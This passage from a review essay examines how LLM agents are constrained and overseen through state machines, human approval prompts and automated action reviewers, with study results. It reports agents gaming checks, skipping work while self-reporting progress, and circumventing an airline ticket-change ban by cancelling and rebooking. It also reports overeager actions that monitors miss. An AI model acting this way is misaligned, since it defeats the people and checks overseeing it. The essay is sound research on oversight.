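- one or more end states, where the run stops
- a list of permitted transitions from one state to another
- a condition on each transition, which must be true before the program makes the move

Engineers have long used state machines to control things like traffic lights. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, applied them to language models. On entering a state, their program carries out that state's actions, which may include calling the model with instructions written for that state. It adds the results to a running record and then calculates:

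next state = δ(current state, record)

The function δ combines the permitted transitions with their conditions. It can simply check a program's output for the word "Error", or it can use a model to judge whether the problem is solved. The loop ends at an end state or after a maximum number of transitions.

The refund job could have five working states:

1. **Verify identity.** Code compares the customer's login with the account that placed the order.
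2. **Check policy.** Code checks the date of the order, and the model decides whether the policy covers the complaint.
3. **Propose.** The model suggests an amount and gives a reason. Code rejects any amount above the price paid.
4. **Approve.** Code approves refunds of up to $200, and a person decides on larger ones.
5. **Pay.** Code sends the approved amount to the card that paid for the order.

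The program moves to the next state only if the current check succeeds. Otherwise the run ends as "declined" or "handed to a person".

If only the Pay state can reach the payment system, the agent can't skip the identity check or pay before approval. It also can't pay twice in one run, because no transition leads back from Pay. A second run could still refund the same order, so the program also needs to check the shop's records. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system for such cases. The model proposes an action, and a separate program decides whether to allow it based on trusted evidence, such as earlier attempts.

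The model can still make wrong judgements within a state. If it mistakes worn-out shoes for faulty ones, the program will take the claim through every stage in the right order and pay it. The agent can also still game its target by rejecting valid claims, because this requires no forbidden transition.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

Describing the five stages in the prompt may not be enough. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model follows such rules only with some probability, because it samples every decision about what to do next. In their example, the job is to fetch and summarize eight web pages. A model in charge of the whole job may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop in ordinary code visits each page exactly once, and the model only writes the summaries.

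Small failure rates add up when there are many rules. If a prompt contains 20 rules and the model follows each one 99% of the time, independently, it follows all 20 in only 82% of cases. A model that follows each rule 99.9% of the time follows all 20 in 98% of cases, but at a shop with 10,000 refunds a month, it would still break at least one rule in about 200 of them.

Wu and colleagues compared their state machine with ReAct, a common design in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result in a free-running loop. They tested both on two sets of tasks, querying databases and using a command line.

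| Task and model | Success, ReAct | Success, StateFlow | Cost, ReAct | Cost, StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 63.7% | $17.70 | $3.82 |
| Databases, GPT-4 | 60.2% | 69.3% | $147 | $36 |
| Command line, GPT-3.5 | 32.5% | 36.0% | $3.28 | $0.63 |
| Command line, GPT-4 | 31.5% | 39.0% | $20.40 | $5.02 |

On the database tasks, most of the savings came from shorter prompts, since each state needs only its own instructions. Wu and colleagues also rewrote the ReAct prompt for these tasks to describe a similar order of steps. The new prompt gave GPT-3.5 about half the improvement that the state machine did, raising its success rate to 57.7%, but it lowered GPT-4's to 57.9%. Current models follow a short list of steps much more reliably, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a state machine would help them.

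Newer evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent that Qi and colleagues built with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of the tasks in 15 steps. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. Qi and colleagues didn't run the leaderboard agent themselves, so differences in tools or prompts could explain part of the gap.

They also overstate their case when they write that the model can't alter the program's path. In their design, the program can prompt the model to pick the next stage and then move to that stage, so the model can choose the wrong branch even though it can't create a new one.

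### Errors that pass the checks

Stages let a system check each piece of work before building on it. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested this on engineering simulations, such as calculating how a shell bends under a load. The agent drafts a plan, an engineer approves it, and the agent works through it one step at a time. For each step, it writes a script, tests it on a temporary copy of the simulation, and either revises the script or adds the result to the main version. The agent requests each transition, and the surrounding program allows only transitions on its list.

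The agent solved six problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. It needed 134 rounds of repair, and 117 of them dealt with a fault in the current step. However, eight faults passed the check on their own step and entered the main version. Two came from the plan and four from steps the agent carried out wrongly. The other two came from steps that were each correct but conflicted with one another, so no check of a single step could have revealed them.

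The state machine worked as designed in both failed runs, but each involved a fault that had passed its own check. In one, the units didn't match between steps, and the agent noticed only when it extracted the results. Its attempted repair damaged the simulation so badly that the run produced no answer. In the other, the answer had the right size but the wrong sign, and neither the agent's checks nor the reviewer caught it.

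Lei and colleagues used a stronger AI model in place of the engineer, and it made 27 corrections over the 18 runs, so the success rate partly reflects that model's help. They also didn't test an agent without stages, so we can't tell how much the stages helped.

Conditions can also depend on the outside world. *SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's request into rules for connected devices, such as "if the robot arm is holding an item, move the belt forward". Before an action, it reads the sensors and blocks the action if its condition is false. For most rules, it also blocks an action that conflicts with another rule.

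The system carried out every required action in eight simulated tasks in homes, greenhouses and factories. An agent without these checks did equally well on the two simplest tasks, but averaged 17% on a doorbell routine that involved changing the volume, notifying the user and restoring the volume. That agent was limited to three rounds of tool calls, which may have lowered its scores on tasks with several actions.

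The experiments left out the parts that matter most for safety. The list of safety constraints, where an emergency-stop rule would go, was empty. Rules that trigger several actions skip the conflict check, and the program runs no checks after an action, so it wouldn't detect that a belt had failed to start. Ashfaq and colleagues do show an emergency-stop constraint in a worked example, but while the emergency stop is on, every action that goes through the check fails, including a command to halt the belt.

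### When the agent reports its own progress

The main criticism of staged agents, made in *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), is that a permitted transition doesn't prove the agent completed the previous stage. Many systems rely on the agent to report that it has finished, so the agent can skip the work and still move on.

These designs commonly have the model assess itself. For the database tasks in StateFlow, the model evaluates its own answer before submitting it. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) has a model score its own ability to answer a question, and a score below 0.75 triggers further research or an admission that it doesn't know. An overconfident model will pass this test and skip the research when it most needs it. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026)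 describes a consultation system that must reach a confidence of 0.7 to leave its diagnosis stage, unless it hits a limit on the number of turns first.

Huang and colleagues compared four agents on a security audit of software with a hidden flaw in its login system. One agent had to pass through fixed stages but reported its own progress within each stage. It converted 25,232 files into readable code, analysed only 19 of them and missed the flaw. The StateGate agent converted 178 files, analysed them all and found the flaw.

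StateGate keeps the agent's claims separate from the official record of progress, which the agent can't edit. A checking program looks for evidence on disk, such as the number of files analysed, and if anything is missing, it sends the agent back with a list of what's needed. The agent gets only the current stage's tools, so it can't start a later stage early.

The single audit illustrates the criticism well, but it is weak evidence that the remedy works in general. Huang and colleagues also claim to prove that compliance with their checks is always 100%. Their formula is (1 − δ)ᵐ, where m is the number of required transitions and δ is the chance that a check fails, so the result assumes that δ is zero. The proof also leaves out agents that can't do the work. A check can stop such an agent from moving on, but it can't make the agent finish.

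Checks are more useful when they test the work itself. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) requires certain reviews to appear in the record before a phase can end. If the agent wrote any files, it also requires a clean security scan. The scan examines the code, while a recorded review shows only that a review was requested.

In the refund job, code can recalculate the age of the order and compare the refund with the price paid. It can also require the model to cite the policy clause it relied on, but it can't easily check whether that clause fits the complaint. StateGate has the same limit, since it can make an agent open the right file but can't make the agent understand the contents.

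A check is also only a proxy for good work, so an agent can game it, as one did with the fake C compiler in SpecBench. Retries increase this risk. If careless work has an independent 5% chance of passing a check on each attempt, it has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 40% chance in ten. The control plane for coding agents allows three automatic repairs per phase and then calls in a person, which limits how many chances bad work has to pass.

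### When nobody knows the steps in advance

An open-ended task may have no obvious list of stages. An agent told to "reduce customer losses" might investigate fraud, rewrite product descriptions or change the packaging, and each would involve different steps. Qi and colleagues accept that it may be better to leave a model in charge of research or brainstorming that has no known structure.

One option is to let the agent work freely inside a state and put strict checks between states. The shop could define four states: investigate, propose, trial and roll out. While investigating, the agent could read whatever it needed in any order but couldn't change anything. It would need a written proposal to start a trial on 1% of orders, then measured results and a person's approval to roll the change out. Qi and colleagues suggest something similar for tasks such as exploring code for security problems,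 with the model choosing each step and the program limiting the number of steps and controlling when the work stops.

This keeps most of the agent's freedom and puts the checks where mistakes would do serious harm. It doesn't prevent gaming inside a state, such as choosing flattering data for the proposal.

The states can also describe the agent's situation instead of its progress. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses facts such as whether the agent can write files, is inside a protected folder or has already taken an irreversible action. A developer can list these facts without knowing how the agent will do the job. The agent is always permitted to halt and hand control to a person. But the method assumes that the listed facts and the next action are enough to predict what can happen next, so leaving out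 an important fact could invalidate its guarantees.

#### Graphs that a model writes

A model can also write a new graph of states and transitions for each task. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for robots. The system checks each plan against the robot's capabilities, but a plan can pass this check and still send the robot somewhere dangerous. The paper reports how often the model produced a usable plan and how long it took.

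In *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a model turns a goal into stages, each with a test that a program can run. The system can report success only after every test along the path has run and passed. Deng proves that such a report is always true if the tests are accurate and together cover the whole goal, and the agent can't bypass them. The coverage assumption is the hardest to satisfy. In one case, the goal was a program that rejected several kinds of dangerous file path, but the model wrote only one test, which the agent passed with a one-line check.

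Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of 1,050 runs, compared with 25.05% for StateFlow on the same tasks. It also succeeded less often, in 8.1% of runs compared with 27.9%, and fixed none of the real software bugs in 750 attempts.

The rate of false reports is low largely because the system rarely starts work. An audit of the generated plan stopped 866 runs before the agent did anything. Of the 184 runs that went ahead, 10 (5.4%) ended in a false report. That is still much lower than StateFlow's rate, though the audit may have let through an easier mix of tasks. Deng argues that an honest failure is better than a confident wrong answer. That is true for unsupervised work, but a shop wouldn't keep an agent that refuses most of its jobs.

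*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) balances safety and usefulness better. A model writes a graph for a request such as "cancel my reservation and refund me", using ready-made procedures for each part. An automated prover then checks whether every path through the graph obeys a set of fixed rules. For example, before it cancels a booking, the agent must confirm that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights, and the refund amount must come from the reservation record. A model drafts these rules from the company's policy, and people check and complete them, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.

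During the task, a monitor compares each proposed action with the same rules and blocks any violation. The agent can depart from the graph, but the graph shows it what to do after a blocked action.

Agents using Soteria broke no rules across 207 tasks and four models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks with it, while the best rival method completed 56% without breaking a rule. On the airline tasks, the generated graph alone left 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with Gemini 3 Flash. Checking the graph and adding the ready-made procedures reduced these only to 12 and 22, and adding the monitor brought both to zero. The safety therefore comes mainly from the monitor's enforcement, and the graph probably helps the agent finish the task.

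On a set of longer tasks, such as managing files and editing documents, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% with Soteria, compared with 30.2% without any enforcement. But without enforcement, it completed only 11.6% of the tasks while following every rule.

Soteria suggests that a developer can control the order of steps in an open-ended task without knowing all of them. The shop could require a trial before any price change and approval before any new policy, and leave the rest to the agent. But someone still has to think of each rule. When Claude Opus 4.5 got around a simulated airline's ban on ticket changes by cancelling and rebooking, a rule about either action alone wouldn't have stopped it, so the airline would have needed a rule against the combination.

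#### Graphs learned from past runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from records of agents' actions. Each state represents the kind of action the agent took last, and a transition means that one action followed another in the records. The graphs for twelve public datasets had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. They matched new runs from the same datasets almost perfectly. They also helped to predict failure. In the best case, a score based on the graph ranked a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time.

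Cho and colleagues use these graphs to predict and monitor behaviour. Enforcing them as limits would be risky because each state records only the latest action. Suppose many past runs went "verify identity, look up order, pay" and many others went "look up order, answer question". The learned graph would also permit "look up order, pay", although no past run had paid without verifying the customer's identity.

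The records also include failed runs and may include gaming, so the graph would permit both. But it would block a good strategy that no agent had tried before. Learned graphs are therefore a poor way to constrain open-ended tasks, though they could help a person notice when a run is going wrong.

### Which experiments measured safety

An agent can be reliable, in that it finishes its job correctly, and still be unsafe because it takes forbidden actions along the way. In the experiments by He and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini completed 48% of the airline tasks when no rules were enforced, but only 34% without breaking a rule.

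| Source | What sets the order | What the experiment measured | Safety or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Developer | Task success and cost | Reliability |
| Qi and colleagues | Developer | Task success | Reliability |
| Lei and colleagues | Fixed states and a reviewed plan | Accuracy of results | Reliability |
| Ashfaq and colleagues | Rules from the user's request | Required and unneeded actions | Mostly reliability |
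| Huang and colleagues | Developer | Completed stages and one hidden flaw | Reliability |
| Ratnayake and colleagues | Model | Usable plans and planning time | Reliability |
| Deng | Model | False reports of success | Safety, for false reports only |
| He and colleagues | Model, within fixed rules | Rule violations and task success | Both |
| Cho and colleagues | Past runs | Match with new runs, prediction of failure | Neither directly |

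Even Soteria's perfect record covers only written rules. The monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so a count of zero is close to guaranteed. If a harmful action breaks no written rule, the monitor allows it and it isn't counted. They corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing their results.

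## Human approval and automated review of free-running agents

Permissions and state machines enforce only the rules someone has written. A reviewer can also object to something nobody anticipated, so review seems well suited to open-ended tasks. But it works only if the reviewer pays attention and understands what the agent is doing.

### Four kinds of review

Each kind of review becomes harder in its own way as a task grows longer and gives the agent more freedom.

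| Kind of review | In the refund job | What a longer, freer task demands |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A clerk confirms every lookup, message and payment | Many more decisions, with less idea of what each action is for |
| Approval at checkpoints | A manager approves the agent's plan, then each change of policy | Judging a plan before anyone knows how it will turn out |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | A clerk watches a live log and can stop the agent | Staying alert for hours and recognizing a problem in time |
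| Inspection afterwards | A manager reads finished cases | Reconstructing a long chain of steps, perhaps after the harm is done |

Approving each action soon becomes impractical. If an agent takes 300 actions and the reviewer thinks about each for 20 seconds, the approvals take 100 minutes.

Inspecting agents' work can also take a long time. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce an answer of two city names. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

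Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that tests agents on its own research tasks. One agent had to calculate each fruit fly's average speed and then average across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

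In the same laboratory, a researcher used a simple plot to check another analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the plot's two lines rose together, something had gone wrong. A person can check such a cue in seconds, but it can't reveal every error, and someone has to know the subject well enough to choose it. When an agent is free to pick its own method, nobody may know beforehand which cue to watch.

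### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on supervision in practice come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

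Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions aren't good evidence that experienced users catch more harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

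Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. At those rates, a simple task with 10 tool calls would include about one with no human involvement, and a complex task with 300 would include about 100. Both percentages are upper limits, because some calls were misclassified as having human involvement when there was none.

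In this respect, constraints loosen as tasks become more complex, the opposite of what the proposal recommends. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving every step becomes harder as the number of steps grows. Complexity isn't the same as openness, but a more open task would have the same problem if it took more steps.

Claude makes up for some of the lost supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

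Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, because such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits commercially when its agents run with fewer interruptions, so its advice needs supporting evidence about what approvals catch.

### Approval fatigue

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the automated alternative to manual approval, it reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It later gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

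A high approval rate doesn't prove that human reviewers are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired or bored, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic described a much more informative experiment in its later announcement. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them that it was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

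The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Testers who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest in other ways. But even the early rate is very low, so fatigue within the session can't be the whole problem.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for an alert user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but the script could contain anything. In the paper's review of 290 user reports, uninformative prompts contributed to 31. In about 80 others, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

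Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review an agent's actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they also use agents more. Careful code review can't make up for careless approvals, since an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

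### Automated reviewers

In auto mode, a second model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action sent to it, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks an action, it reviews the action again with more reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

A blocked agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system calls in a person. Anthropic published these error rates:

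| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting shared files after a request to tidy up. The second stage makes auto mode far less annoying, but it lets more of these actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

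The chance of missing at least one overeager action grows over a long task. If an agent attempts five such actions and the reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one will get through 61% of the time.

Auto mode still did far better than the paid testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 89.6%. A typical human reviewer would therefore have added almost nothing, though a careful one might add much more. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

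OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those. A person had to answer three requests instead of 720. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

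Both companies tested their own products, although Anthropic also hired outside evaluators. Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation.

These reviewers also look mainly for damage and security breaches, not specification gaming. They may not block an agent that writes test answers into its program or a refund agent that rejects valid claims, so someone still has to check the quality of the work.

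### Finding errors in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people oversee agents, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, a description of every action and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. Of the attempts that finished, one of nine went wrong when the agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten when it had to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve when it had to compare the costs of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Another saw that the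 agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

Some errors came from choices that nobody had specified. The aquarium charged different prices on different days and gave local residents a discount, so the agent had to make assumptions. A more open task leaves more of these choices to the agent, and the reviewer has to notice each one.

The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the list. The tasks differed between designs, so these figures are only suggestive. But participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasized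 process the most.

For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. They compared it with the original display.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, all judgements (out of 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
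| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. With the new display, participants were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, possibly because the interface put a green check mark next to each requirement the agent had assessed as met.

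The study is too small to rule out a benefit. Participants could also use a browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Still, a company that judged the new interface by its reviewers' speed and confidence would have considered it a clear success.

### What supervision does to the supervisor

Fatigue passes after a rest, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents also weakens the skills that oversight depends on. A reviewer needs to know the work, think critically and keep track of what the agent is doing. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, so the more an agent does, the less prepared they are for the rare case when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

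Training could make matters worse if a company treats users' approvals as a sign that its agent did well. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce more of them, and the next review becomes even less careful. The agent can then win approval without doing better work. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

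The evidence for lasting loss of skill is also indirect. Much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from people's own reports. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, so it can't show that skills fade over months. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. This difference makes the user's job harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

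Their remedies don't depend on the argument about skills. A reviewer can write down a decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence it. Companies can group related actions into one review, rotate staff, schedule breaks and have reviewers regularly do the work without AI. They can also plant known errors to measure how many reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers might start to focus on what is measured.

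Passi and Singh focus on what companies give their reviewers. They argue that effective oversight takes knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it is doing, control over it and the chance to intervene in time. Companies tend to offer the last of these, in the form of a pause button or an approval prompt, because that is easier than explaining what the agent has done. The reviewer then becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. (Passi worked on both papers, so they aren't independent of each other.)

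Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also recommend that organizations using agents should secure access to the logs and give reviewers the training, time and authority to stop a run. The second proposal seems more important, because the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested already linked each requirement to the steps behind it, and people still missed nearly half of the errors.

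### Fewer checks in better places

Requiring more approvals can weaken oversight. Suppose a shop requires a clerk to approve all 300 actions in a long job, and one of them is dangerous. If the clerk performs like Anthropic's testers and has already answered 50 prompts, the chance of stopping that action is about 5%. If the clerk reviews only the ten actions the software rates riskiest and the dangerous one is among them, the chance is about 17%. Even if the software included the dangerous action only a third of the time, the clerk would be slightly more likely to stop it than with all 300 prompts.

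Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the checks off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that nearly half of command-line users have a standing rule that allows any command, or one that is nearly equivalent. A strict policy can therefore leave some agents with no review.

People could review fewer actions if software can recognize the ones that matter. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would ask two or three times in a job with 300 actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests three levels: the agent takes routine actions freely, announces moderately risky ones and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, and waits for approval before anything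 irreversible or expensive.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar policy in a system for scientific computing. By default, agents can edit files in the user's project without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter their own permissions. They also have to ask before submitting a large computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for ordinary commands.

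The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests that a system could learn from its user and stop asking about actions the user always approves. This would be risky because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?*, after interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying 115. A system that learned from Anthropic's testers might stop asking about dangerous commands.

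Another option is to have people review plans, which seem to get more attention than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, so they don't prove that people spot danger better in plans. A sensible-looking plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out, as many of Magentic-UI's did. For an open-ended job, the shop would also need checkpoints during the work, such as before a trial and before a new policy applies to all customers. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

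Choosing where to put the checks is difficult, though. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

Before relying on a clerk to approve an agent's refund decisions, a shop can test how well the clerk catches errors. Each month it could add 20 decisions it knows are wrong to the clerk's queue, and have the clerk decide some cases before seeing the agent's answer. If the clerk catches only three of the 20, requiring more approvals won't help much. The shop would do better to shorten the queue, give the clerk more time per case or limit what the agent can do without review.

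## Choosing how tight the constraints should be for a given task

Constraints can make an agent less useful. A plan fixed in advance can stop it from finishing its job, and a clerk who approves refunds all day could be doing other work. A shop therefore has to compare the harm it expects a constraint to prevent with the usefulness it expects to lose.

### A model of the trade-off

The following model is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to data.

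expected loss = L·p·e^(−c) + k·c

Here p is the chance that the agent games its task when nothing constrains it, L is the harm if it does, c is the strength of the constraint, and k is the usefulness lost per unit of constraint. Each unit of c removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so the first unit prevents a lot of harm and later ones prevent less and less, though they all cost the same. The expected loss is lowest when a little more constraint would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens at:

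c = ln(L·p/k)

If L·p is smaller than k, even the first bit of constraint costs more than it saves, and the best c is zero. With L = 100, the model gives:

| p | k | Best c | Loss with no constraint | Loss at the best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.69 | 10 | 8.5 |

Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 calls for a much tighter constraint. But if k, the constraint's burden, also grows tenfold, the best c goes back to 0.69. So a more open-ended task should have tighter limits only if L·p grows by a larger factor than k.

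As a task becomes more open-ended, an agent's exploit rate and k, the degree to which constraints hinder it, may well both grow. GPT-4o's exploit rate more than quadrupled on the hard versions of Thaman's tasks, which on its own would add about 1.5 to the best c, though those tasks were harder, not more open-ended. For a plan fixed in advance, k seems to rise steeply with openness, judging by how badly the security system CaMeL did on open-ended tasks. But keeping an agent away from its grader's files should hinder it about as little on an open-ended task as on a closed one.

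Using the cheap constraints first makes sense. Suppose L = 100 and p = 0.1, and the shop has a cheap constraint (k = 0.5) that can supply at most two units, plus an expensive one (k = 5). After two cheap units, the expected harm falls to 1.35, so the expensive constraint is no longer worth adding. The total loss is 2.35, compared with 8.5 with the expensive one alone.

Uncertainty about p is another reason for caution. With k = 0.5, a shop that assumes p is 0.01 when it is really 0.1 loses 3.35 more than it had to, while a shop that makes the opposite mistake loses only 0.70 more. If the two values seem equally likely, the best c is 2.4, which is closer to the tighter setting. People usually know less about how an agent might game an open-ended task, so they have some reason to choose tighter constraints for it even when their best guess about the risk is the same.

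The model also assumes that more constraint always lowers the risk, which may not hold for human approval because of approval fatigue.

### Rules based on autonomy

Regulators can't measure p and k for every agent, so they rely on features that are easier to observe. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of an AI system. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, an annotated copy of the text. This definition is close to L·p, with autonomy as a separate consideration. The article has no formula for weighing the two, so companies with similar agents could reasonably choose different levels of oversight.

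Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it probably doesn't cover a shop's refund agent. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely. The article does not require them to approve every action.

Its strictest requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Matching a face is a narrow task with one right answer, but the limits are tight because a mistake could seriously harm the person identified.

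*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has companies rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how closely people supervise it, how many systems it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. An agent is high-risk if it scores a 3 on any dimension or is at the top of a five-level autonomy scale, where the user only observes. Low-risk agents need documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. High-risk agents need measures such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

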